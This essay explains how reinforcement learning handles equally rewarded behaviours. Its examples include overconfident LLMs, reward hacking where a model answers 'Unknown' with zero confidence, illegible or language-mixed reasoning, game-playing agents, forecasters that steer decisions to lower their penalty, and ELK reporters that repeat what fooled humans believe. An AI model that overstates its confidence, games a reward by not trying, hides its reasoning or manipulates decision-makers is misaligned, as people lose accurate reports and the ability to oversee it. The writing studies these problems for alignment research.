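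Accuracy improved too, so some of the increase in confidence could have been justified. But on HotpotQA, Qwen 2.5 was right only 66% of the time after training. Even if it gave every right answer the highest possible confidence, its average confidence in wrong answers must have been at least 98%. Before training, its average confidence across all answers was 90%, so it had become more confident in its wrong answers as well as more accurate.

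Calibration error alone would hide this change. It fell in five of the seven cases, because accuracy rose by more than confidence did.

The prompts also told the models that confidence would affect their scores. Qwen 2.5's prompt said that higher confidence would earn more for a right answer and less for a wrong one. This was false because the correctness reward did not depend on confidence. A model that followed the prompt would have had a reason to report its uncertainty, but training still weakened the link between confidence and accuracy. The written incentive was therefore not enough to preserve honesty without a matching reward.

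### What could have pushed confidence upwards

The equations for tied answers do not directly predict this rise, because they describe a single choice between complete answers. Here the model gives its answer first and then states its confidence, which can no longer affect the reward.

The number the model writes gets the same advantage as the answer before it, whatever the number is. Whether the answer is right or wrong, the updates to each number's probability therefore cancel on average, as in the earlier example of two answers that always earned the same reward. If nothing else influenced the numbers, they would drift only at random.

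Random drift alone is an unlikely explanation for seven increases, especially when confidence started between 75% and 95% and had more room to fall than to rise. The comparisons share models and datasets, so they aren't independent tests, but they suggest a systematic cause. Shared weights are a plausible one, since updates that make a model commit to an answer may also make it sound sure. Clipping could also contribute by favouring numbers that were already common, but the experiments don't separate these causes.

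Chance also affected the confidence that models stated. In one run with the correctness reward, Qwen 2.5 settled on a confidence of about 10% for modified HotpotQA and stayed there for hundreds of steps while its accuracy improved. When Tan and colleagues repeated the training from the same starting model, average confidence reached 97%. They suspect that the model in the first run had confused the 0–100 scale with a 0–10 scale, because its written analysis often still expressed high confidence. The correctness reward would not correct that mistake because it does not score confidence.

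The same problem appeared in runs with two strictly non-hackable rewards, including the one with the Brier penalty. Under that reward, if a model is right 40% of the time, claiming 10% confidence lowers its reward by an average of 0.09 per answer. But when the model gives "10" in nearly every sampled answer, training has few examples of a better number to reinforce. A strict incentive therefore does not guarantee honesty within a finite run.

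### How large the penalty needs to be

Tan and colleagues compared several strictly non-hackable rewards that differ in how much they penalize false confidence. Their Overconfidence-k rewards penalize overclaiming less than underclaiming, and become more like a plain correctness reward as k grows. The Brier-log hybrid, which other researchers proposed, penalizes extreme overconfidence heavily.

The table shows what a model would lose on average by claiming to be 99% sure when its chance of being right is 66%. It also gives the calibration error of Qwen 2.5 after training with each reward:

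| Reward | Cost of the false claim | BigMath error | DeepMath error | HotpotQA error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Correctness and Brier | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

Overconfidence-1000 is strictly non-hackable, but it barely improved calibration on HotpotQA, apparently because a penalty of 0.01 per answer was too small to matter over 500 training steps. It improved calibration more on DeepMath, where the model was right only 42% of the time and the penalty for claiming 99% confidence was about 0.035, more than three times as large.

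The low DeepMath error for Overconfidence-1000 is weak evidence that the model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Its average confidence was 50% and its AUROC was only 0.54, so it had learned to report about 50% whatever the question, which can be enough for fairly good calibration. With the Brier penalty, AUROC was 0.66.

The Brier penalty lowered Qwen 2.5's accuracy by less than two percentage points on every dataset. The Brier-log hybrid lowered it more on DeepMath, to 26%, compared with 42% under the correctness reward. Tan and colleagues suggest that a heavy penalty on confident mistakes leads the model to produce more low-confidence answers early in training. Those answers are less likely to be right, so the model has fewer successes to learn from.

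A penalty can also be large enough to make failure pay. If the Brier penalty is doubled, an honest model with a probability p of being right earns

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1),

which is negative whenever p is below one half. A model with a 30% chance would lose 0.12 on average by trying its best, but it could earn zero by answering "Unknown" and stating a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. The stated confidence is honest, but the model has stopped trying to answer. Their third condition, that an honest model's reward never falls as its chance of being right improves, rules this out.

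All three models did worse on the hard HotpotQA questions with the doubled penalty than with the correctness reward. Qwen 2.5's accuracy on them fell from 21% to 10%. On one question, six of its eight sampled answers were "Unknown" or something similar, each with a confidence of 0. But the predicted failure did not always occur. Qwen 3 reached 69% accuracy on DeepMath with the doubled penalty. With only the Brier penalty and no reward for correctness, accuracy fell to 3% or less on every dataset.

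### Agents that stopped writing normal language

Reasoning text, unlike a confidence statement, comes before the answer and can affect it. A reward that ignores wording may still favour a particular way of writing if writing that way leads to more right answers. Two ways of writing get the same average reward only if they lead to right answers equally often.

In an early example from 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained programs to bargain over books, hats and balls, which were worth different amounts to each side. The programs first imitated human dialogues and then learned by reinforcement from the value of the deals they reached. When both sides learned at once, their messages drifted from human language into a kind of shorthand. The team avoided this by having the learning program negotiate with a fixed copy that still wrote like a person.

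The reward depended on the deal, not the English. If both programs adopted the same unusual phrasing, they could bargain just as well, so normal English and the shorthand could earn the same reward, like the two colour codes in the first section. A fixed partner favours normal English because it can interpret only the language it learned from people.

In 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described a related problem with R1-Zero, a reasoning model it trained with rewards for correct answers and a required format. The model's reasoning became hard to read and mixed languages. For the next version, R1, DeepSeek added a reward based on the share of words in the intended language. It reported that this slightly reduced performance but made the reasoning easier to read.

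A slight loss would mean that the languages weren't quite tied, but the loss may depend on the model and the task. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment in which training a small model with an accuracy-only reward reduced language consistency to zero. Adding a reward for consistency restored it without reducing accuracy. Consistent and inconsistent reasoning seem to have earned the same accuracy reward, or nearly the same, so that reward did not favor the language that people wanted.

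The same paper cites evidence that training with GRPO tends to return a model's reasoning to its dominant language. The reward may be the same whichever language the model reasons in, with pretraining determining which one it uses. Alternatively, the model may earn more reward in its dominant language because it reasons better in the language it has seen most.

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that R1 still mixed languages despite DeepSeek's extra reward against it. It also found that, on questions in neither English nor Chinese, smaller models trained to imitate R1's outputs mixed languages more than the models they were built from. A habit that reinforcement learning leaves in one model can therefore spread to others through imitation, without any further reward.

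### Does the unusual text help the model compute?

Unusual wording may survive training because it is useful. A Chinese term might express an idea in fewer tokens, or a model might have learned a mathematical method mainly from text in one language. If so, the wording that people see as a defect earns more reward on average than ordinary English would.

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) offers some support for this view. It examined checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on mathematics with GRPO. The model mixed languages more on held-out English problems as training progressed. Among responses to the same problem, those that mixed languages earned higher rewards on average than those in a single language. The researchers conclude that GRPO reinforced mixing because the mixed responses had higher advantages.

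Comparing responses to the same problem controls for problem difficulty, but it doesn't show that language mixing caused the success. Suppose half of a model's attempts start with a good method and succeed 80% of the time, while the other half start with a poor method and succeed 20% of the time. If the model mixes languages in 60% of the good attempts and 40% of the poor ones, mixed responses succeed 56% of the time and single-language responses 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points even if mixing has no effect.

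Policy gradient can tell these cases apart better than a comparison of whole responses. Suppose a model has written part of its reasoning and switches language next with probability s. Let r₁ be its average reward if it switches and r₀ its average reward if it does not, both starting from the same partial text. The average push on the log-odds of switching is proportional to

s(1 − s)(r₁ − r₀).

If switching does not affect the expected reward from that point on, training does not directly reinforce it, even if mixed responses do well overall. But updates that strengthen the good method could still make switching more common through shared weights. The reported advantage of mixed responses is therefore consistent with both explanations.

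*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* gives more direct evidence that language affects accuracy. When the researchers restricted reasoning to Latin or Chinese characters, models did significantly better on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. On these questions, a correctness reward would favour reasoning in a language the model knew better over reasoning in the language of the question, even if the person asking could no longer follow it. But because the experiment restricted models to one script, it is stronger evidence for choosing a strong language than for mixing several.

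Evidence about illegible reasoning is also mixed. In 2025 Arun Jose found that many reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning write partly illegible reasoning and then give a readable answer. Accuracy fell sharply when a model had to answer using only the legible parts, yet among repeated attempts at the same question, legibility did not predict success. Deleting a passage removes both its content and its style, so the fall in accuracy shows that the illegible passages contained something useful, but not that they had to be illegible. Comparing repeated attempts comes closer to testing style, and that result fits better with a tie, in which legible and illegible reasoning earn the same reward.

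### Experiments that could settle the question

In the most direct test, researchers would stop a model just before it switches to Chinese, continue one copy in Chinese and another with the same idea in English, and compare how often each reaches the right answer. This would estimate the difference r₁ − r₀ that policy gradient responds to. With accuracy near 50%, it would take 5,000 continuations of each kind to get the standard error of that difference down to one percentage point. Researchers would also need to repeat the test at many points, since switching might help in some places and hurt in others.

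To test longer passages, researchers could translate a model's unusual reasoning into plain English, keeping every step, and then ask the model to finish from the translation. If accuracy stayed the same, the original wording was not necessary. If accuracy fell, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might be less used to continuing text that someone else wrote. Paraphrasing ordinary English reasoning in the same way would show how much of the fall comes from the rewriting.

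Training with random rewards would test whether mixing can spread without any advantage. If mixing increased as much under random rewards as under a correctness reward, usefulness could not be the main cause. The test would need several runs, because random drift can increase or decrease mixing. If runs from the same starting model ended with similar accuracy but very different amounts of mixing, that would also suggest that mixing and not mixing earn equal reward.

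Developers could also vary the size of the reward for consistent language. If readable and unusual wording lead to equally accurate answers, even a small reward should eventually restore readable reasoning without lowering accuracy, provided the model still sometimes reasons readably. If unusual wording helps, a small reward should leave much of it in place, and a reward large enough to remove it should lower accuracy even after further training. The further training matters because a model that has practised one style may do worse at first when it switches to another.

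The same approach would work for confidence statements, where the correctness reward is clearly flat. Researchers could train many copies of one model from different starting levels of confidence, with and without clipping, and keep the answers fixed while training only the part that states confidence. If confidence then stopped rising, the updates to the answers would be the likely cause of the earlier rise, and if it kept rising only with clipping, the likely cause would be clipping.

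## Board and card games in which tied moves led to odd play

Games are useful test cases because their rules define the reward exactly. If a Go program earns 1 for any win, then a move that leads to a win by half a point is tied with a move that leads to a win by 30 points.

### Go programs that win by half a point

In Go, two players place stones to surround territory, and the player with more points at the end wins. The second player gets a bonus, usually 7.5 points, and the half point rules out draws. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players in 2016 and 2017, aimed to win by any margin, however small. Michael Redmond, a professional player who reviewed games that AlphaGo played against itself, often saw the winning side lose points carelessly near the end. It might lead by 1.5 or 2.5 points with 20 moves to go and finish ahead by 0.5, the smallest possible margin.

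If conceding two points reduces a program's chance of losing from 2% to 1%, a reward for winning strictly favours the concession. But some of AlphaGo's late moves seem to have lost points without making the win any safer.

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, introduced a training method that many others copied. Before each move, the program explores hundreds of possible continuations. A neural network gives each move an initial probability, and the search then spends more effort on moves that look better. The network then learns to predict how the search divided its effort. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, points out that when all moves have the same value, this division roughly follows the initial probabilities. When moves are tied, the network therefore mostly learns to reproduce the probabilities it already assigned.

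Noise can gradually weaken those habits. During training, the search mixes the network's initial move probabilities with random ones, which get a quarter of the weight and on average favour no move. Suppose a position has two legal moves, both winning, and the network gives them 80% and 20%. After the noise, the first move has an average probability of 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 50% = 72.5%. If the network learned to match this, the next round would lower the average to about 67%, and the preference would keep fading. Small errors in the network's estimates also affect which winning move it plays.

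### Adding the score to the reward

Wu's own program, KataGo, tries to win by more points as well as to win. A win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the final lead x adds

c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b),

where b is the width of the board and x₀ is the lead that the network predicts at the start of each search. Wu initially set the weight c to 0.5 and reduced it to 0.4 after two days of training.

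On a full-size board, where b is 19, losing two points in an otherwise certain win now lowers KataGo's utility by about 0.027, as much as a drop of 1.3 percentage points in the chance of winning. KataGo may therefore accept a slightly riskier move to keep the points. The curve flattens at larger margins, so gaining 100 points adds only about 13 times as much utility as gaining two, and KataGo gains little by risking a won game for a huge margin.

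Wu added this term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for playing handicap games. He did not measure its separate effect on strength, but KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, a strong program from Facebook, with about a fiftieth of the computation. In a separate test, a two-day run reached a rating of 1,329 when the network was trained to predict the final score and who would own each part of the board, and 1,139 when it was not. Predicting the score helps the network learn, but doesn't by itself reward the program for winning by more.

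Some moves remain tied even when the score counts. Near the end, passing and playing on can lead to the same score, so KataGo has a tiny bias towards passing, which makes games slightly shorter.

### Aimless moves in won chess positions

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source project that applies AlphaZero's method to chess. A chess game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, with no margin of victory. In won positions, Leela often moved its pieces back and forth without making progress, which its developers called "shuffling", or gave pieces away for nothing.

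Contributors discussed the problem in *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* (2020), a thread on the project's forum. Dietrich Kappe wrote that the endgame results were already quite good and "the games are just ugly". Another contributor explained that Leela gives up pieces when it predicts the same result or a better one, and that this doesn't hurt its rating because ratings depend only on results.

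Some of the odd moves were probably mistakes. One user reported that a Leela network solved 64 of 100 endgame problems, while Stockfish 11, a conventional chess engine, solved 97. Another user replied that the network was probably more than a year old and that the project had made considerable progress since.

A move can also make no difference against one opponent but reduce the chance of winning against another. Warren Smith described a tournament game in which Leela gave up its queen in what he assumed was a drawn position. The game would have been a draw either way against perfect play, but keeping the queen might have given Leela a chance to beat a fallible person. Smith suggested training Leela against weaker and stronger opponents as well as equal ones.

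### Giving Leela a reason to finish

Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced a "moves left head", an extra network output that predicts how much longer the game will last. The developers hoped it would lead the search to shorter wins, and that networks trained on the resulting games would learn not to shuffle pieces without making progress.

According to Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, the bonus for a shorter win is at most 0.03 on a scale where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, or 1.5 percentage points of expected score. By default, the bonus applies only when the estimated value of a position is above 0.80 or below −0.80, and in losing positions it favours longer games. The developers introduced it cautiously, setting the threshold at 1.0 in Leela Chess Zero's *lc0 v0.26.0-rc1*, so the bonus had no effect unless users changed the settings.

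Reports of the moves-left head's effects are informal. Pfannschmidt, a Leela developer, wrote in *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?* that with suitable settings Leela would favour the quickest win and probably shuffle much less. Richardson said in *Lc0 Game Length* that the feature did not appear to make Leela stronger but did tend to reduce "trolling", the users' name for its odd endgame play. Smith (2021) compared trolling to slack play in Go in *KataGo* and said that KataGo did not have the problem. A contributor replied that the Leela project lacked the experiments to tell whether the moves-left head had helped. According to the 2020 thread, an earlier attempt to make Leela's endgames look better had weakened its play.

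### Private codes in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. The maximum score is 25. Players can see everyone's cards except their own. A player can use a limited supply of hints to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. Playing three cards out of order ends the game.

A hint can carry extra meaning if the players share a code. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), hinting "blue" tells a partner to play the leftmost card. Red would work just as well, because swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) explains that there are 120 ways to rearrange five colours, so a code that depends on colour can have up to 120 versions that earn the same score.

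In self-play training, one program controls both players, so they can develop a shared code. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents with SAD, then a leading method for Hanabi, using four network designs and three random seeds for each. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with themselves but 2.52 when paired with one another (cross-play). In one pair, an agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner treated the hint as "play your second card".

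These codes earn the same reward, like the two colour codes in the first section, so nothing in the reward leads separately trained agents to choose the same one.

### How Other-Play removes arbitrary choices

Hu and colleagues introduce their solution with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9, but only if both players choose the same lever. An agent trained by self-play learns to choose one of the nine and earns 1 when paired with itself. Two agents trained separately this way match only one time in nine, so they earn about 0.11 on average.

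Other-Play trains an agent with a partner that uses the same policy under a random relabelling of the game. If J is the average reward, π₁ and π₂ are the players' policies, and φ is a relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged, it maximizes

the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all φ.

In the lever game, relabelling turns the choice of a particular 1-point lever into a random choice among all nine. Choosing one therefore scores only 0.11 on average during training, as it would with a stranger. Relabelling doesn't affect the 0.9 lever because it is unique, so choosing it still scores 0.9. This makes it the best choice under Other-Play by 0.79, although self-play would never choose it.

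In general, relabelling both players in the same way changes nothing, so relabelling one at random gives the same average result as relabelling each independently. Other-Play therefore finds the policy that does best when each player uses a randomly chosen equivalent version of it. Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses Other-Play, no other method would give the partner's designer a higher payoff, and that no other stable choice of training methods gives a higher payoff. Both results assume that the designers know the game's symmetries and have no shared labels to help them choose.

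In Hanabi, each player sees the colours in a different random arrangement in every training game, so if a player used the five colours to signal five card positions, the partner would understand the intended position only one time in five on average.

The next table also includes an auxiliary task, in which agents predict whether cards are playable, discardable or unknown:

| Training method | Average score in self-play | Average score in cross-play |
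|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play greatly improved cross-play and lowered the self-play score by no more than 0.04. So the agents could do almost as well without codes that depended on particular colours.

The auxiliary task improved cross-play more than Other-Play did, although it left the game's reward unchanged. Hu and colleagues suggest that the task encouraged agents to act on information about the actual cards. With Other-Play alone, agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly, while those with more complicated networks developed different strategies.

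Other-Play removes only the ties that its relabellings cover. One agent learned to use any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a code that still works when the colours are relabelled. Training a population of agents did not produce high cross-play scores either, perhaps because a population can develop a private code just as a pair can.

### Human partners and later tests

Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board-game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. With the Other-Play agent, people averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent. The self-play agent came from earlier work, so Other-Play may not account for the whole difference.

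Later methods use symmetries beyond those in the rules. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) uses transformations that preserve the average reward of the best self-play policies, so they can connect tied codes that rearranging the colours would not. Agents trained with 11 of these transformations cooperated well with one another. Applying the transformations to already trained agents also improved cross-play in every group tested.

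Most of these studies test agents that run the same code and differ only in their random seeds. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether Other-Play also works across different implementations in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* They trained 176 agents for Yokai, another cooperative game, using 22 implementations that differed in details such as initial weights and learning rates. They discarded 11 implementations whose agents played poorly even with themselves. Among the rest, agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from another, a difference well within the margin of error.

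The result suggests that Other-Play can make agents' choices robust to many details of training. But Wolski and colleagues did not run the same comparison with ordinary self-play, so the experiment does not show how much of this robustness came from Other-Play. They cite 2025 work in which changing the reward for varied actions meaningfully affected cross-play under ordinary training.

### Which games resemble untruthful reports

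A slack move in a won game does no harm under the stated objective, because the program still wins. People may dislike it, but only because they want something the reward leaves out. An arbitrary Hanabi code also does no harm during training, but when the partner changes, it lowers the score, which is the objective itself. Leela's queen sacrifice falls somewhere in between, since it might matter only against a weaker opponent.

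In both kinds of game, designers lost control over which of several equally rewarded behaviours the agents learned. This is not evidence of a tendency to deceive, because players make no claims when they move in Go or chess, and Hanabi's rules require every hint to be true. Hanabi partners also share a score, so an agent gains nothing by misleading its partner. The Hanabi agents misunderstood one another because they had learned different codes.

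Hanabi is still the closer analogy for untruthful reports, because the effect of a message depends on how someone responds to it. If a model's grader ignores a false claim such as "I checked this twice", the claim is as harmless during training as a slack move, but it can cause harm once a person relies on it. Developers could test for this with a version of cross-play, giving the model's reports to people who took no part in training and measuring whether those people make good decisions.

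## Alignment proposals in which honesty or compliance is only tied for best

Some proposals for controlling advanced AI would remove an agent's reason to lie or resist people without giving it a reason to be honest or cooperate. A learned policy could then drift towards lying or resisting. The options may also not be exactly tied, which would leave the agent with a small but strict incentive to misbehave.

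### Forecasts about options that nobody takes

People could use an AI system only to forecast the results of their options, and make the decisions themselves. Suppose a company can invest in solar or wind energy, and its AI adviser believes that solar has a 67% chance of making a profit and wind a 40% chance. The adviser states a probability for each, and the company picks the investment with the higher stated probability. The company then applies a Brier penalty to that forecast alone, because it never finds out what the other investment would have earned.

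| Stated chance for solar | Stated chance for wind | Company's choice | Adviser's expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 40% (both true) | Solar | 0.22 |
| 67% | 10% | Solar | 0.22 |
| 67% | 60% | Solar | 0.22 |
| 30% | 40% | Wind | 0.24 |

No report does better than the truth, but any forecast for wind below 67% does just as well.

Now suppose the true chances of a profit are 50% for solar and 25% for wind. If the adviser is honest, the company chooses solar and the adviser's expected penalty is 0.25. If the adviser instead claims that solar has only a 20% chance but forecasts wind accurately, the company chooses wind. This lowers the adviser's expected penalty to about 0.19 and halves the company's chance of a profit. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives this example, adapted from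 a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm.

To see when steering pays, let p be the true chance of success for the better option and q the chance for the worse one. An honest forecast of p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), so steering the company to the worse option saves the adviser

p(1 − p) − q(1 − q) = (p − q)(1 − p − q).

This is positive whenever the two chances add up to less than 100%. They add up to 107% in the first example and 75% in the second. The Brier score favours outcomes that are easy to predict, such as near-certain failure, so it steers a company with two poor options towards the poorer one.

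*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes the same problem in a decision market, where a company chooses between solar and wind and each expert earns the amount by which they improve on the previous forecast for the chosen option. The market gives solar a 67% chance of success and wind 40%. An expert agrees about wind but believes solar has only a 33% chance. If the expert reports both beliefs honestly, the company chooses wind and the expert earns nothing, because the wind forecast was already right. If the expert reports solar honestly but claims wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and the expert earns 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

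Othman and Sandholm proved that these problems have no simple solution with a single adviser. Hudson (2024) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules* that if a scoring rule treats all outcomes alike and the company always takes the option with the best forecast, the rule cannot guarantee both that the company gets the best option and that the forecast for it is honest.

### Which training methods teach a forecaster to steer

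*Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein and Hudson) studies a single forecast that can influence its own outcome. Ordinary gradient training on the score takes the outcome as given and moves the forecast towards it, so it does not reward influencing the outcome. Policy gradient training does, because it reinforces any forecast that scored well, including one that scored well by changing the outcome.

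The company's adviser would face the same difference. Ordinary gradient training corrects the forecast for the chosen investment but lets the other forecast drift. If the adviser overrates wind so much that the company chooses it, the results bring the forecast down. But if the adviser underrates solar and the company therefore avoids it, the company never gets the results that would correct the mistake. An adviser that starts in the last row of the table would stay there, even though honesty would lower its penalty from 0.24 to 0.22.

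A policy gradient could escape from that position by trying higher forecasts for solar. With true chances of 50% and 25%, however, it would also find that underrating solar raises the score. The same scoring rule can therefore lead to drift under one training method and to what looks like deliberate manipulation under another. Treutlein and Hudson add that developers could accidentally restore the incentive, for example by choosing training settings based on forecasters' total score.

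Hudson tested steering in small neural networks that forecast the outcome of each action in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training gradient included the effect of the forecasts on the decision. Without any safeguard, accuracy on the chosen actions improved most, but accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply. The decision-maker's results stopped improving at about the same time. The experiment shows that networks can learn to steer when steering improves their score, but it does not test drift at a tie.

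### Taking every option some of the time

Chen and colleagues prove that in a decision market, experts have a strict incentive to be honest about every option only if the company might take each one. Suppose two experts disagree only about an option the company will never take. Any given report would earn either expert the same expected score, so no payment rule can make each of them prefer to report their own belief. There are exceptions with a single expert, but Chen and colleagues doubt they would be useful in practice.

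The company must also divide each penalty by the probability of taking that option. If it takes wind 10% of the time, it multiplies the wind penalty by 10 to make up for testing that forecast so rarely. The adviser then expects the same total penalty as if the company tested both forecasts every time. Claiming a 20% chance for solar when the truth is 50% adds (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09 to that expected total, and the adviser no longer gains anything by steering the company.

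Randomizing means sometimes taking an option that looks worse. If wind has a 25% chance of a profit and the alternative has a 50% chance, choosing wind 10% of the time lowers the company's average chance of a profit from 50% to 47.5%. Choosing it 1% of the time lowers that average by only a quarter of a percentage point, but makes the adviser's score much noisier, because the penalty is multiplied by 100 on the rare occasions when wind is chosen. Misstating wind's chance by 10 percentage points raises the adviser's average penalty by 0.01. The noise in the average wind penalty would take about 8,000 decisions to shrink to that size if wind were chosen 10% of the time, and about 80,000 if it were chosen 1% of the time.

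Hudson points out that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad option at random. A hospital, for example, would not check a forecast by giving one patient in a hundred a treatment it expected to be fatal. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests scoring forecasts against something the decision-maker can observe for every option, such as its own noisy evidence about each one. Like peer prediction, this doesn't require the true outcome, but it depends on how informative the substitute is.

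### Paying advisers by results or making them compete

A company could instead give its adviser a share of the profits. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, analyse an expert who recommends one option and predicts its result. One simple payment that fits their theory is

my − m²/2,

where m is the expected value that the expert states and y is the value the company obtains. An honest expert who recommends an option with a true expected value of μ earns μ²/2 on average, so better options pay more. If a profit is worth 1 and a loss 0, recommending solar at 50% earns 0.125 and recommending wind at 25% earns 0.03. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare such payments to selling the expert shares in the project at rising prices. The expert buys until the next share costs more than it seems to be worth, which reveals the expected value.

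A payment that never rewards an expert for a bad recommendation provably cannot strictly reward honesty about anything in the predicted result except its expected value. For example, an expert could report that a project will certainly return 50, or that it is equally likely to return 0 or 100. Both reports have an expected value of 50, so the expert must earn the same for either, and honesty about the details is only tied for best. Any extra reward for getting the details right would tempt the expert to recommend projects whose results are easy to predict.

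Boeken and colleagues found a way to avoid this problem when a company knows that its options differ in expected value by at least some minimum amount. The company can add a strictly proper score for the chosen option, scaled so that it can never outweigh that difference. The expert then has a strict incentive to describe the chosen option accurately, but a forecast about a rejected option still affects the payment only if it changes the choice.

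Payments by results require the company to put a number on every outcome. Hudson considers this a serious obstacle when the decision-maker is trying to express human values to a powerful AI. Hudson instead proposes using two forecasters and paying each its own score minus the other's. Steering the company towards a predictable option raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains. Suppose the company believes the more favourable forecast for each option. If one forecaster gives solar 20% and the other honestly gives it 50%, the company chooses solar and the honest forecaster outscores the other by 0.09 on average.

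Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this contest, the company takes the best option and receives honest forecasts for it. Honesty about the rejected options is only tied for best, although a wild exaggeration may let the rival gain an advantage. The company could make honesty strictly best for every option by always choosing one on which the forecasters disagree. But forecasters with even slightly different information would always disagree, so the company's choices would not depend on what it wants.

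In the experiments with small networks, competitive training prevented steering. It also reduced steering that a network had already learned. When the two competing forecasts differed slightly, it did so faster than removing the reward for steering.

### Two reporters that fit the same training data

Developers can avoid rewarding influence by training a forecaster only on past events. Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that past data contain no cases in which the forecaster's predictions changed the outcome. A forecaster that ignores its influence and one that would exploit it can therefore tie on training loss but behave differently once people start to act on the forecasts.

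Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a similar problem with systems that have more information than the people who train them. They start with a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning program then searches for actions whose predicted sensor readings look good. Some of these actions might tamper with the cameras, and the model might contain the information needed to detect this. They aim to train a reporter that answers questions using the model's information.

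Suppose the question is whether a painting is still in a museum. One reporter, the direct translator, uses the model's representation of the painting to report where it is. Another, the human simulator, predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. If people label every training example correctly, both reporters answer them all correctly and have the same loss. If a thief later replaces the live footage with an old recording, the translator reports that the painting is gone, while the simulator reports that it is still there.

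Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* says that an AI in this position would decide for "inscrutable AI reasons" or flip a coin. The earlier evidence on implicit bias suggests that, under gradient descent, the result would depend on the reporter's starting point and on which kind of answer is easier to learn.

The tie is exact only if the labels are perfect. If a thief fooled the labellers in one training example out of 100, the simulator would match all 100 labels and the translator only 99. Training would then strictly favour the simulator. Removing doubtful examples would restore the tie but would not favour the translator. Better-informed labellers would make fewer mistakes, but a reporter could learn to simulate them too.

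### Attempts to favour the direct translator

Developers could add a regularizer, a term in the training objective that favours some reporters over others with the same accuracy. For example, it could penalize complicated or slow reporters. This would help if reading the model's knowledge were easier than simulating a person. But if the model represented the world very differently from us, translating its knowledge could be harder than simulating a person, and the penalty would create a strict incentive to simulate people. Rewarding consistent answers has a similar weakness, because a person who has been fooled can hold consistent false beliefs.

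Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding a reporter for answers that vary more, or that respond more to changes in the model's internal state. This could favor a translator, whose answers change with the facts, over a human simulator, which may give the same answer whenever the footage looks the same. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible.

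Suppose people know that footage like this is genuine 90% of the time. In 10% of cases, the random reporter says the painting is gone, just as often as the translator does. But it chooses those cases arbitrarily, so it detects only 10% of the thefts and is right 82% of the time. A plain simulator that always says the painting is there would be right 90% of the time, yet the regularizer would favor the random reporter.

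These counterexamples show that a penalty could fail, but they don't show that it would in practice, and experiments give some reason for optimism. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites 2022 work in which language models could often estimate whether their own answers were right, and in which researchers found, without using labelled answers, directions in a model's internal activity that tracked the truth. This is evidence that the models have the knowledge they would need to report honestly.

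*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) comes closer to testing the tie. It used models that answered as a truthful character, Alice, or an untruthful one, Bob, and tested whether Alice's knowledge could still be read while the model was answering as Bob. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could fit Alice's answers by tracking either the truth or the answer the model was about to give. Probes of the middle layers usually kept tracking the truth when the model answered as Bob. But Bob's errors were artificial and systematic, and a model that had learned to predict the judgments of mistaken humans might store its knowledge differently.

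In evaluation-conditioned training, developers vary how reliable the evaluator is and tell the model its reliability. They then ask the model to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. Since no training example comes from an ideal evaluator, several ways of extending the pattern could fit the data equally well. They would again be tied, and other features of training would determine which one the model learns.

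### An agent that doesn't care about its off switch

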